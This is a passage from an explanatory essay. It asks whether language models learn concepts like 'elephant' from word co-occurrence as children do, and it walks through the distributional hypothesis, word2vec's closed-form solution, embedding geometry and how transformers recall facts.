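# Do language models learn concepts from word co-occurrence the way people learn them from stories, the senses and teaching?

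## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers build it from a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights, and set the weights by training the network on an enormous quantity of writing. The trained model can describe an elephant and its diet, or write a story about one. Linguists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far this ability resembles a person's knowledge of elephants. Their disagreement continues an older one about whether a word's meaning lies in its use alongside other words or in its connection to the world.

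One common argument is that language models and people get their knowledge from different sources. On this view, a model learns the word "elephant" only from the words that appear with it, such as "trunk" and "grey", whereas a child has seen an elephant at the zoo, looked at picture books and listened to a teacher. People who make this argument often use it to explain why models need so much text. Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) estimates that a twelve-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while a leading model trains on tens of trillions of words and pieces of words.

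### The argument in four steps

1. A language model learns about elephants only from which words appear together in text.
2. A child learns about elephants from the senses, from stories and from teaching.
3. A model and a child therefore acquire the concept of an elephant in different ways.
4. This difference explains why a model needs so much data, and better teaching might reduce the need.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Step 1 concerns machines, and researchers can test it by examining what goes into a model's training and the numbers that come out. Step 2 concerns people, so the evidence has to come from studies of children and of adults who lack one of the senses. Step 4 is a claim about causes. A proper test would compare two learners that differ only in where their concepts come from, but a child and a language model differ in other ways too.

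Step 3 is ambiguous, because "in different ways" can describe how someone learns a concept or what they end up learning. One person may learn a city from a map and another by walking around it, and both may end up giving the same directions. Step 2 also lacks the word "only", which step 1 contains, so it allows that people learn some things as a model does. Children hear and read a great deal of language, and they may learn some of what they know about elephants from it much as a model does.

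Even if steps 1 and 2 are both true, step 4 can still be false, because language models may need so much data for some reason other than the source of their concepts. Researchers call a learner sample-efficient if it needs little data to reach a given level of performance, and systems that make little use of text can also have poor sample efficiency. Self-driving systems, for example, learn mainly from cameras and other sensors, yet they train on billions of miles of driving, while a teenager needs a few dozen hours of practice. This comparison overstates the teenager's efficiency because, as Knoche points out, the teenager has already spent almost two decades seeing and moving about. But it still shows that a neural network can need vast amounts of data without getting its knowledge from words.

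Knoche accepts part of the argument, something close to its first three steps. In Knoche's view, a child learns most of what a word means without language and then attaches the label, as when someone points at a striped, horse-shaped animal and says "zebra". A model that has only text must work out the meaning from the words around it. Knoche considers this one of several reasons that models need more data than children. Another is size, since the brain appears to have many more connections than the largest models have weights, and larger networks need less data to reach the same level. Knoche doubts that better teaching matters much, because children pick up most of what they know without anything like a curriculum.

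Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to the essay that people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly need sight. Yet by Byrnes's rough estimate, more than 99 per cent of the sensory data that reaches the brain is visual. This counts against any version of step 4 that depends on the quantity of sensory input. It doesn't show whether a learner needs some contact with the world, because blind people can still touch, hear and move.

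### One sentence on its way through a model

Given the sentence "The elephant lifted the log with its trunk," the program first cuts it into tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. Words in other languages are often split more finely, and the book gives the example of a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens.

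The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (or vector) that represents the token inside the network. Each list has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of*. Training sets these numbers, and a single number in the list for "elephant" usually has no readable meaning such as "large" or "grey".

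Each list also works as a set of coordinates, giving its token a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, called the model's latent space. Distance and direction in this space carry information. For example, "dog" lies closer to "cat" than to "chair". Each token starts at the same position in every sentence. Calculations in the network then adjust that position to fit the context, so the model can treat the trunk of an elephant differently from the trunk of a car.

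Finally, the model predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Given "The elephant lifted the log with its", it might assign a high probability to "trunk", a lower one to "tusks" and one near zero to "spoon". To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses the same operation to set the weights. The training program presents the beginning of a real sentence, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly so that "trunk" becomes more likely in that position. Jurafsky and Martin liken this to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and is told the right answer after each mistake. No step in the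 procedure specifies that an elephant is an animal. But a model that has learned that roses are flowers can more easily predict a sentence such as "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers," and the same goes for elephants and animals.

Most models that people use have also been through three later stages of training. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses, such as a request to explain to a six-year-old what a trunk is for and a suitable explanation. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has chosen one and rejected the other. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it works on multi-step problems with checkable answers, such as how much hay five elephants eat in a week if each eats a given amount a day. Once the model is trained, users can still give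 it new information in the prompt, for example that an elephant named Ruby is afraid of ducks. The model can use this information in its answer without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

These later stages cast doubt on the word "only" in step 1. A person's choice between two answers, or a check that a sum is right, gives the model information beyond which words appear together in existing text. Images cast further doubt on it. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, notes that newer models are multimodal, meaning that they learn from pictures or other material as well as from text, and the leading models of 2026 routinely accept images. "Learns from text alone" is therefore true of only some models. An experiment on a text-only model tests step 1 fairly directly, while an impressive answer about elephants from a current commercial system could be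 partly due to training on millions of photographs.

### The distributional hypothesis

The American linguist Zellig Harris proposed the idea behind step 1 in "Distributional Structure" (1954), before computers could make much use of it. He proposed that words which differ in meaning also differ in distribution, that is, in the surroundings in which they occur. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, quotes the central passage, where Harris wrote that if A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, the distributions of A and B will often differ more too. Harris's example was "oculist", which shares nearly all its surroundings with "eye-doctor" but only some of them with "lawyer".

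This claim offers a measure of how far apart two words are in meaning, but it does not connect either word to anything outside language. Harris also knew that it had exceptions. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) cites his example "bumped into a pole", which can describe either a minor accident or a chance meeting with someone from Poland.

The more famous formulation comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" in an essay in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis* (1957). Firth was discussing the word "ass", which often appears in phrases like "you silly ass", and held that this habitual company is one of the word's meanings. He also wrote that sentences such as "Cows give milk" indicate *part* of the meaning of their words and distinguish cows from tigresses, which do not appear in such sentences. The rest of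 the meaning had to come from other sources, including what Firth called the context of situation, which covers the people present, what they are doing, and the relevant objects and events around them. A parent at the zoo who points and says "elephant" would supply such a context.

Harris and Firth, the two linguists whom computer scientists usually cite together for the distributional hypothesis, held different views. Brunila and LaViolette argue that the field has used both to support a narrow notion of meaning, internal to language, which fits Harris far better than Firth. The slogan people most often quote in support of step 1 of the elephant argument comes from Firth, although his full theory is closer to step 2.

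Neither formulation covers how anyone learns a word. Harris was describing a method for linguists. The proposal that people learn word meanings from distribution came later, and Boleda credits it to the psychologists Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais in 1997. The idea is that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, so a learner who notices the similar contexts can infer the meanings from them. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, someone who knows "hard" but has never met "difficult" could work out much of its meaning from seeing both words near mentions of steep hills and decisions. This is called distributional learning. Jurafsky and Martin cite evidence that children acquire most of their vocabulary as a by-product of reading and, if that is right, children and language models share at least one method of learning words.

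The popular version of step 1 also confuses two senses of "near". "Elephant" and "trunk" often occur in the same sentence. Co-occurrence statistics record this by counting how often words appear near one another, compared with what chance would give. "Elephant" and "rhinoceros" may share a sentence less often, but they have the same neighbours ("herd", "poachers", "grey"), and one can often replace the other. Sahlgren argues that a model that records which words co-occur captures the first relation, and one that records which words share neighbours captures the second. In the vector spaces that Boleda describes, words get similar positions when they occur in similar contexts, so closeness in the space is a better guide to what an elephant resembles than to what parts it has.

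### What counts as having the concept of an elephant

Philosophers dispute what concepts are but disagree less about what they are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes them as the building blocks of thoughts, crucial to sorting things into categories, drawing inferences, remembering and learning. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a concept, which is a mental representation that refers to things in the world, from the information a thinker stores about those things. A zoologist and a four-year-old can both think about elephants, though they have very different information about them. That information includes sensorimotor features, such as how an elephant looks, sounds and smells, or what it takes to ride one.

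To compare people with machines, it helps to define a concept as something that lets a learner sort things into kinds, infer their properties and think about them when they are absent. Researchers can test each of these abilities.

One test of whether a child or a model has a concept is sorting instances. An experimenter shows the child pictures, or gives the model pictures or descriptions, and asks which are elephants. The pattern of mistakes is informative, as well as the score, since people are slower and less accurate with atypical members of a category, such as penguins among birds.

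A learner with the concept can also infer properties. A person told only that an animal in the next field is an elephant will expect it to be heavy, to breathe air and to have elephant parents. Such inferences can override appearances. In work by the psychologist Frank Keil, children reliably said that an animal that started as a skunk but came to look and behave like a cat was still a skunk.

A person's word can refer to the right things even when the person sorts them wrongly. If a child takes a distant rhinoceros for an elephant, that is a mistake because the child's word "elephant" refers to elephants. Most philosophical theories hold that reference depends on some relation between the thinker and the world, which is why critics of language models emphasize grounding, a connection between a word and what it is about, for example through perception or action. Quanta Magazine compares embeddings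 to coordinates on a map with no territory underneath. Boleda distinguishes two complaints about grounding. The first is that the model's knowledge comes only from text, a problem that multimodal training resolves. The second is that a model cannot connect "the cat", said on a particular afternoon, with the particular cat in the room. Models that take images partly address this, for instance by captioning photographs quite accurately, but Boleda regards the matter as unresolved.

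The fourth ability is using the concept in new combinations. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this a condition of having concepts at all, which he called the generality constraint. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. Similarly, someone who understands that the elephant chased the dog should understand that the dog chased the elephant. They should also understand a sentence about an elephant that repairs watches, even though very little has been written about such elephants.

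Success on one test does not guarantee success on another. English speakers easily tell the sound of "r" from "l" without needing a concept of either sound that they could use in deliberate thought. We still tend to infer a lot from a person's success on a single test, and *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why this is usually reasonable. Someone who can define a haiku correctly can probably recognise one too, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of structured ways, and a few well-chosen questions can rule those out. A model may misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, so even if it defines "elephant" perfectly, an experimenter still has to check whether it can sort pictures of elephants from other pictures.

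## How does counting neighbouring words tell a model anything about elephants?

Step 1 of the elephant argument almost exactly describes word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Word2vec gives every word in a vocabulary a vector and adjusts the vectors as it works through a text. When two words appear within a few words of each other, it brings their vectors into closer alignment, and it pushes apart the vectors of pairs drawn at random. It has no other input, so any information about elephants in its vector for "elephant" came from co-occurrence statistics. A modern language model has more to draw on, so word2vec is a better test of how much a model can learn from counting neighbouring words.

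For years researchers knew what objective word2vec was trained to optimise, but not which word vectors the training would produce. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found an exact solution for a close approximation of word2vec. Researchers can calculate the approximation's final vectors from the word counts, without training a model.

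### From counts to coordinates

Take a window of, say, 16 words on either side of each word in the text. The co-occurrence probability P_ij is the share of all word pairs within these windows that consist of words i and j, and P_i measures how common word i is in those pairs. If words were placed at random, P_ij would equal P_i times P_j. "The" often appears near "elephant", but it often appears near other words too, so their co-occurrence probability is close to what chance would produce. "Tusk" appears near "elephant" less often than "the" does, but far more often than chance would predict for such a rare word.

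The usual measure of this departure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI = log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

PMI is zero for a pair that meets as often as chance predicts, positive for a pair that meets more often and negative for one that meets less. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec's ideal solution is a set of vectors whose inner products equal the PMI of each pair. (The inner product of two vectors comes from multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It is large when both vectors are long and point the same way.)

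That ideal is out of reach in practice, because matching every pair exactly takes far more numbers per word than the few hundred a word vector usually has. The program has to compress, and PMI is an awkward thing to compress. A pair that never meets has a PMI of minus infinity, and pairs that hardly ever meet have very large negative values, so a standard fitting method spends most of its effort on them. Karkada and colleagues found that their approximation of word2vec aims at a better-behaved quantity, which they call M*:

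M* = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

This is the actual probability minus the chance probability, divided by their average. It ranges from −2, for words that never occur together, up to a limit of 2. For pairs that occur together at close to the chance rate, it is almost the same as PMI.

M* is a square table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. The word vectors come from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector gives each word a score. If you multiply each entry in a word's row by the score of the word in that column and add up the products, you get the row word's own score times a fixed number. This number, the eigenvalue, is the same for every row. A large positive eigenvalue marks a pattern that runs through much of the table. Karkada and colleagues proved that if each word's vector has d numbers, those numbers are the word's scores on the d eigenvectors with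 the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. During training, the model learns these patterns one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest eigenvalue.

The proof covers a simplified word2vec, so its value depends on how closely the simplification matches the real program. To check this, the researchers used two billion tokens of Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per word, and tested the vectors on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" The real word2vec got 68.0 per cent right, vectors calculated directly from M* got 66.3 per cent, and vectors calculated from PMI got 8.4 per cent. The M* calculation took about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

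Some of the patterns are easy to interpret. The words closest to the first direction are personal names such as "Jones" and "Frank", which are common in Wikipedia's biographies. The second direction concerns government, and the third concerns geography. By the hundredth direction, the closest words have no obvious theme.

### A language with five words

The example below illustrates what the compression does, using invented counts for a language with only five words. Each cell shows how many times two words appear in the same window, and the diagonal shows how many times a word appears near another occurrence of itself.

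| Invented counts | elephant | rhino | trunk | grey | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **elephant** | 8 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| **rhino** | 12 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 4 |
| **trunk** | 18 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| **grey** | 18 | 24 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| **car** | 4 | 4 | 18 | 6 | 28 |

Every row adds up to 60 and the whole table to 300, so all five words are equally common and the count expected by chance is 12 in every cell. "Elephant" and "trunk" appear together 18 times. Their P_ij is 18/300, or 0.06, compared with 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, expected by chance. That gives a PMI of 0.41 and an M* of 0.4. "Elephant" and "car" appear together only 4 times, for an M* of −1. "Elephant" and "rhino" appear together 12 times, as expected by chance, so their M* is 0 and that cell alone shows no association between them.

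This M* table has only one eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue (about 2.1), so each word gets a single number as its coordinate.

| Word | M* with elephant | M* with rhino | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| elephant | −0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| rhino | 0 | −0.4 | 0.58 |
| grey | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| trunk | 0.4 | 0 | −0.14 |
| car | −1 | −1 | −1.13 |

A reader can check the result by multiplying the entries in the "elephant" column by the coordinates and adding the products. The total is about 1.05, or 2.1 times the coordinate of "elephant".

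"Elephant" and "rhino" end up side by side because both often appear near "grey" and rarely near "car". "Trunk" lands between the animals and "car" because it appears near both, even though "elephant" appears near "trunk" 1.5 times as often as near "rhino". Multiplying two words' coordinates gives the relation that the compressed version assigns to them. The compression has added a relation between "elephant" and "rhino", which rises from 0 to 0.29, and lost the one between "elephant" and "trunk", which falls from 0.4 to −0.07. With only one number per word, it also can't distinguish an animal from its colour. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word and lose much less.

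The M* table shows why closeness comes from shared neighbours, which Sahlgren distinguishes from plain co-occurrence. Appearing together affects only the cell where one word's row crosses the other's column, whereas closeness depends on whole rows. In a vocabulary of 25,000 words, each row has 25,000 cells, so shared neighbours can easily outweigh that one cell, and two words can be close without ever appearing in the same sentence. But in a language of only five words, a count of zero would give "elephant" and "rhino" an M* of −2, enough to keep them from being close.

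### Learning about words that are not on the page

In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) proposed that people learn word meanings from how words are distributed, and their proposal relies on such indirect evidence. They pointed out that "gears" and "brakes" tend not to occur together, but both occur with "cars". Similarly, a writer who uses "overweight" usually doesn't need "corpulent". Landauer and Dumais argued that this kind of inference could explain why children's vocabularies grow so fast.

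American seventh graders, who are about twelve, learn the meanings of 10 to 15 words a day. They must learn most of them from reading, because most English words hardly occur in speech and teachers directly teach less than one a day. But when researchers tested children before and after they read a passage, the children had learned only about one word for every 20 paragraphs. A typical child reads about 50 paragraphs a day, which accounts for only two or three words. Landauer and Dumais proposed that children learn the rest without reading those words that day, because each paragraph also slightly improves a reader's grasp of words that do not appear in it.

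They tested the idea with latent semantic analysis, a precursor to word2vec that counts how often each word appears in each passage. The passages came from 30,473 articles in an encyclopedia for young students and contained about 4.6 million words. They then reduced each word's counts to about 300 numbers, using a compression closely related to the one above. They tested the model on 80 questions from a test of English as a foreign language, each asking which of four words was closest in meaning to a given word. The model got 64.4 per cent right, while applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5 per cent.

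The model's score depended mostly on the compression. After a correction for guessing, it was about 53 per cent with 300 numbers per word, 16 per cent with no compression and 13 per cent with only two or three numbers. Landauer and Dumais explain the benefit with an example of three houses. Someone on a hill tells a listener that he estimates house A is 5 units from both B and C, and that B and C are 8 units apart. He then adds that all three stand on one straight road. The two shorter distances must add up to the longer one, so the listener corrects the estimates to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. In the same way, fitting thousands of rough estimates about words into a limited space corrects each estimate in light of the others, provided the space has about the right number of dimensions.

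To separate direct from indirect learning, they replaced a test word with a nonsense word in a chosen number of passages to control how often it appeared. They also varied the amount of other text. More of either improved learning, and each helped more when there was more of the other. They then estimated the effect on a seventh grader who had read about 3.8 million words. Reading one more paragraph added about 0.05 words to the child's vocabulary through the words it contained, and about 0.15 through its effect on all the others. At 50 paragraphs a day, the child would learn about 10 words, three quarters of them indirectly.

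The match with the children's rate depends on several estimates, including how much children read and how well encyclopedia articles stand in for their books. It also concerns only knowledge of which words have similar meanings. Landauer and Dumais set aside grammar, pronunciation and what words refer to. They also accepted that a model could solve the same problem from the same data in a different way from a child. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of step 4. The encyclopedia text was about as long as what a seventh grader has read, so learning from co-occurrence does not inherently take trillions of words. But the amount of text a learner needs depends on what it has to learn, and choosing synonyms is a modest task.

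### Why animals separate from plants first

Word2vec is never given the fact that elephants are animals. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) asked whether counts of neighbouring words already contain it.

They took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that links each noun to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". The links form a tree, or nearly one, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. On average, co-occurrence falls as this distance grows. For instance, after allowing for how common each word is, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism". The decline is roughly exponential, and in Nava and Wyart's fitted curve, M* falls by about 70 per cent with each link.

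They used this one regularity to derive the form of the eigenvectors. The proof assumes an idealised tree in which every branch divides in two and M* depends only on distance. The first eigenvector gives every word a score of the same sign, so it carries little information about categories. In a tree of organisms, the second gives plants and animals opposite signs. The next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees, and later ones separate finer categories, such as daisies and poppies.

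Word2vec learns broad divisions first because they involve more words. The split between plants and animals appears in every row for a word in either group, and these small tendencies add up to a large eigenvalue. A split between two kinds of flower appears in only a few rows, so its eigenvalue is smaller. Since word2vec learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first, it should separate elephants from oak trees well before it separates elephants from rhinos.

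Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on many 15-word trees from across WordNet. They used word2vec-style vectors calculated from Wikipedia, and the vectors that Gemma 2B, a Google language model with two billion weights, uses to score each candidate for the next token. In both cases, the leading directions matched the theory much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words. The match is a tendency across many words and varies a lot from pair to pair, and the analysis leaves out ambiguous words.

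This result also changes how to read an earlier finding by Kiho Park and colleagues, that a language model represents "bird" roughly as "animal" plus a further component at right angles to it. They explained this arrangement by its usefulness, since it lets a model switch from "bird" to "fish" without changing "animal". Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors they built from the fitted curve alone, without a language model. They conclude that the arrangement may be useful to a model, but that its usefulness doesn't produce it. A tidy hierarchy inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model has a special mechanism for reasoning about categories.

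### Months in a circle, states on a map

The evidence is more striking for the seasons and the layout of a country than for categories, though people would say they know all three from experience. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word vectors calculated from 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The vectors for the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order, and those for the years from 1700 to 2020 lie along a curve. For the American states, positions along the leading directions change gradually across the country, as latitude and longitude do. The researchers found the same shapes inside Gemma 2 2B, a later version of the model that Nava and Wyart used.

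The months form a circle because how often two of them appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January, for example, appears with February more often than with July. Each row of the M* table for the months is therefore roughly the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a table are waves. The largest eigenvalues belong to the slowest waves, a cosine and a sine that each rise and fall once a year. Month number m gets the coordinates cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), up to a constant, which places the twelve months evenly around a circle. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve.

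The fit isn't perfect. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years appear alongside unusual words. Karkada and colleagues also had to set aside Gemma's strongest direction for the states because it reflected spelling, picking out names made of two tokens, such as "New York" and "West Virginia".

To test whether the circle merely restates which months appear together, the researchers removed that information by setting every pair of months in the co-occurrence table to exactly the chance level. They describe this as deleting every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they edited the table itself. Every month-with-month cell then had an M* of 0, like the cell for "elephant" and "rhino" in the five-word language. With vectors of 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order.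 The inner products of their vectors even came close to the deleted co-occurrence values.

The circle survives because many other words are tied to the time of year. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often with "August". Each gives a little evidence about where the months belong, and together they determine the order. When the researchers built a small table from only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the month pairs still at chance, the circle came back. Number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore it.

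Blanking out the months changes 144 of the table's 625 million cells. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow with the number of seasonal words in the vocabulary, but the effect of changing those 144 cells does not, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors barely change.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why "king" still relates to "queen" as "man" does to "woman" after all the word pairs in the analogy are removed from the text. By the same reasoning, "elephant" should stay close to "rhino" even if no sentence in the corpus mentions both, as long as there are still sentences about herds, poachers and waterholes. The information about what an elephant is like is spread over thousands of sentences, many of which don't mention elephants.

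Other researchers have found such structures for colour and temperature too, and Karkada and colleagues call them "a form of perceptual grounding". A model whose colour words form a colour wheel has learned something right about how colours relate to one another from text alone. But "grounding" is a generous term for this, because the wheel connects "red" only to other words, such as "orange" and "purple", and not to red things.

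### What the geometry does not explain

These proofs all concern the final positions of word vectors, and they strictly apply only to models like word2vec. The evidence for Gemma is that the same shapes appear in it. Nobody has yet derived those shapes from the way models like Gemma are trained, although *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified form of that training and also traces concepts to the main patterns in the statistics of the text.

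Even a complete theory of the shapes would leave out much of what a language model does. Word2vec gives "May" one vector for both the month and the verb, which pulls it out of place on the circle. Gemma has the same problem when given the word alone. But if the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades as the model adjusts the vector to its context, which a fixed table of counts cannot do. The circle also places April five steps after November, but some other part of the model has to do the arithmetic.

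Ignoring word order leaves a larger gap. Latent semantic analysis treats "the elephant chased the dog" and "the dog chased the elephant" as the same passage because they contain the same words. Word2vec's window barely distinguishes them either. A learner limited to these counts could place "elephant" near "rhino" and far from "car" without being able to tell who chased whom.

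## What does a modern language model do beyond placing words near one another?

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer starts as word2vec does, with one fixed embedding for each token. It then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a new vector for every token using the tokens that came before it. These layers allow a model to keep track of who chased whom.

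### "The elephant lifted its", step by step

A common word like "elephant" is often a single token, but rarer words and names need several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". No single embedding stands for Mennea, so the model's layers have to combine the pieces into a representation of him.

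Each layer then updates the vector x of every token by adding two things to it:

new x = old x + a + m

The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The term m comes from a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one token's vector at a time. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector for "its" accumulates information as it passes through the layers.

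To compute attention, the layer derives three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of "its" by the key of each token so far to give each one a score. Suppose the scores are 0 for "The", 3 for "elephant", 2 for "lifted" and 1 for "its" itself. The layer raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into weights of 0.03, 0.64, 0.24 and 0.09. It then adds up the four value vectors in those proportions, so most of what "its" receives comes from "elephant". A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and training determines which tokens each head weights most heavily. Each token can receive information only from itself and the tokens before it.

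The MLP supplies information that is not in the sentence. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to a switchboard whose fixed wiring, set during training, connects some features to others. When the vector contains a pattern that marks an elephant, the MLP can switch on associated features, such as ivory or Africa.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector for "its" with a vector for every token in the vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities. If training has gone well, "trunk" gets a high probability.

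### How stored facts reach the prediction

Geva and colleagues traced this process for simple facts in two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those the model completed correctly (here with "Apple"). They applied the final prediction step to a vector from an intermediate layer to find out what it contained, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then counted how many were distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

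In GPT-2, the best single embedding among a subject's tokens scored 19 per cent on average, while the vector at the subject's last token scored nearly 50 per cent by the upper layers. For "Iron Man", that vector's top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Most of the increase in score came from the early MLPs. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut the score by about 88 per cent, while switching off the same number of early attention layers cut it by less than 30 per cent.

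Even when a vector holds many facts about a company, the model still has to extract the right one. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, such as "is owned by", had the largest effect at somewhat earlier layers. They concluded that information about the kind of answer required reaches the last token first, and that the model then uses attention to extract the answer from the subject's vector. In 68 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's eventual answer already ranked first in the output of at least one attention layer.

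If the elephant sentence works in the same way, early layers add information about trunks, tusks and herds to the vector for "elephant", and attention at "its" picks out something an elephant can lift.

More recent models also recall facts in their early layers, but in a less orderly way. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. With the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they froze the vector for "Angela Merkel" at successive layers to find the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. They then fed individual layers the vectors from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, to see which layers the answer depended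 on. A typical fact needed several layers, not always adjacent, and for more than 80 per cent of facts a different set of layers could also produce the answer. It's unclear whether the models ever use these alternatives in normal operation.

The type of component that matters most also varies between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that early MLPs matter most in GPT and Llama models, as in the 2023 work, but that early attention matters more in models based on Qwen. What a model has learned about elephants is therefore spread over the weights of many layers, which add it to the vector when the word comes up.

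Pictures do not always trigger the same recall as text. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) examined LLaVA-style models, which attach an image-processing network to an existing language model. The original language models recalled facts both in early layers at the subject's tokens and in later layers at the end of the prompt. Given images, the combined models recalled facts only in the later layers. Such a model may recognise an elephant in a photograph without fully using what it learned about elephants from text.

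### The elephant in the room and the elephant at the waterhole

A word with several senses, such as "trunk", starts with a single embedding, which the model's layers then adjust to the context. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes this initial embedding as roughly an average of the vectors each sense would have, weighted by how common the senses are.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tracked how three models of very different sizes adjust a word's vector to fit its sentence. They used "mouse", for example, in one sentence about a cat in a kitchen and another about replacing batteries. The word's two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers. They moved closer together in the late layers, but swapping them there still carried over about 95 per cent of the other sentence's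 ten most likely next tokens. The distance between vectors is an imperfect measure of meaning, because in some test sentences the clarifying words come after the ambiguous one. In "The bank of the river was muddy", a model that uses only earlier words has not reached "river" when it processes "bank".

The same limit applies to the word "elephant". It has the same vector at every layer in "Nobody mentioned the elephant in the room" and "Nobody mentioned the elephant at the waterhole", because the preceding words are the same. The sentences diverge at the next token, and the vector for "room" or "waterhole" can reflect the whole phrase. The vector for "elephant" can differ only if the words before it differ, as in "The directors ignored the elephant" and "The lions ignored the elephant".

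An idiom like "the elephant in the room" also has a meaning that its separate words do not supply. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, studied 245 idioms that also make sense literally, mainly in the small model Llama 3.2 1B. A typical prompt was "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where "old" or "sick" fits the figurative meaning and "angry" the literal one. Disabling attention at the idiom's tokens in a single early layer lowered the total probability of figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of literal ones by 0.16. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) also reports that figurative meanings are retrieved in early layers.

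The network also carried the literal meaning along a separate path. When an earlier sentence favoured that meaning, for example by mentioning a vending machine that had swallowed someone's coins, the early layers retrieved the idiom less strongly and later attention layers shifted the balance further towards the literal meaning. A model should similarly be able to read "the elephant in the room" literally after a paragraph about a circus animal loose in a hotel.

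### What next-token prediction rewards

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to reduce its surprisal, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Mechanisms that improve prediction, such as those that track word order, lower surprisal, so training tends to develop them.

Consider these two texts:

- The mouse frightened the elephant. The frightened animal was the elephant.
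- The elephant frightened the mouse. The frightened animal was the mouse.

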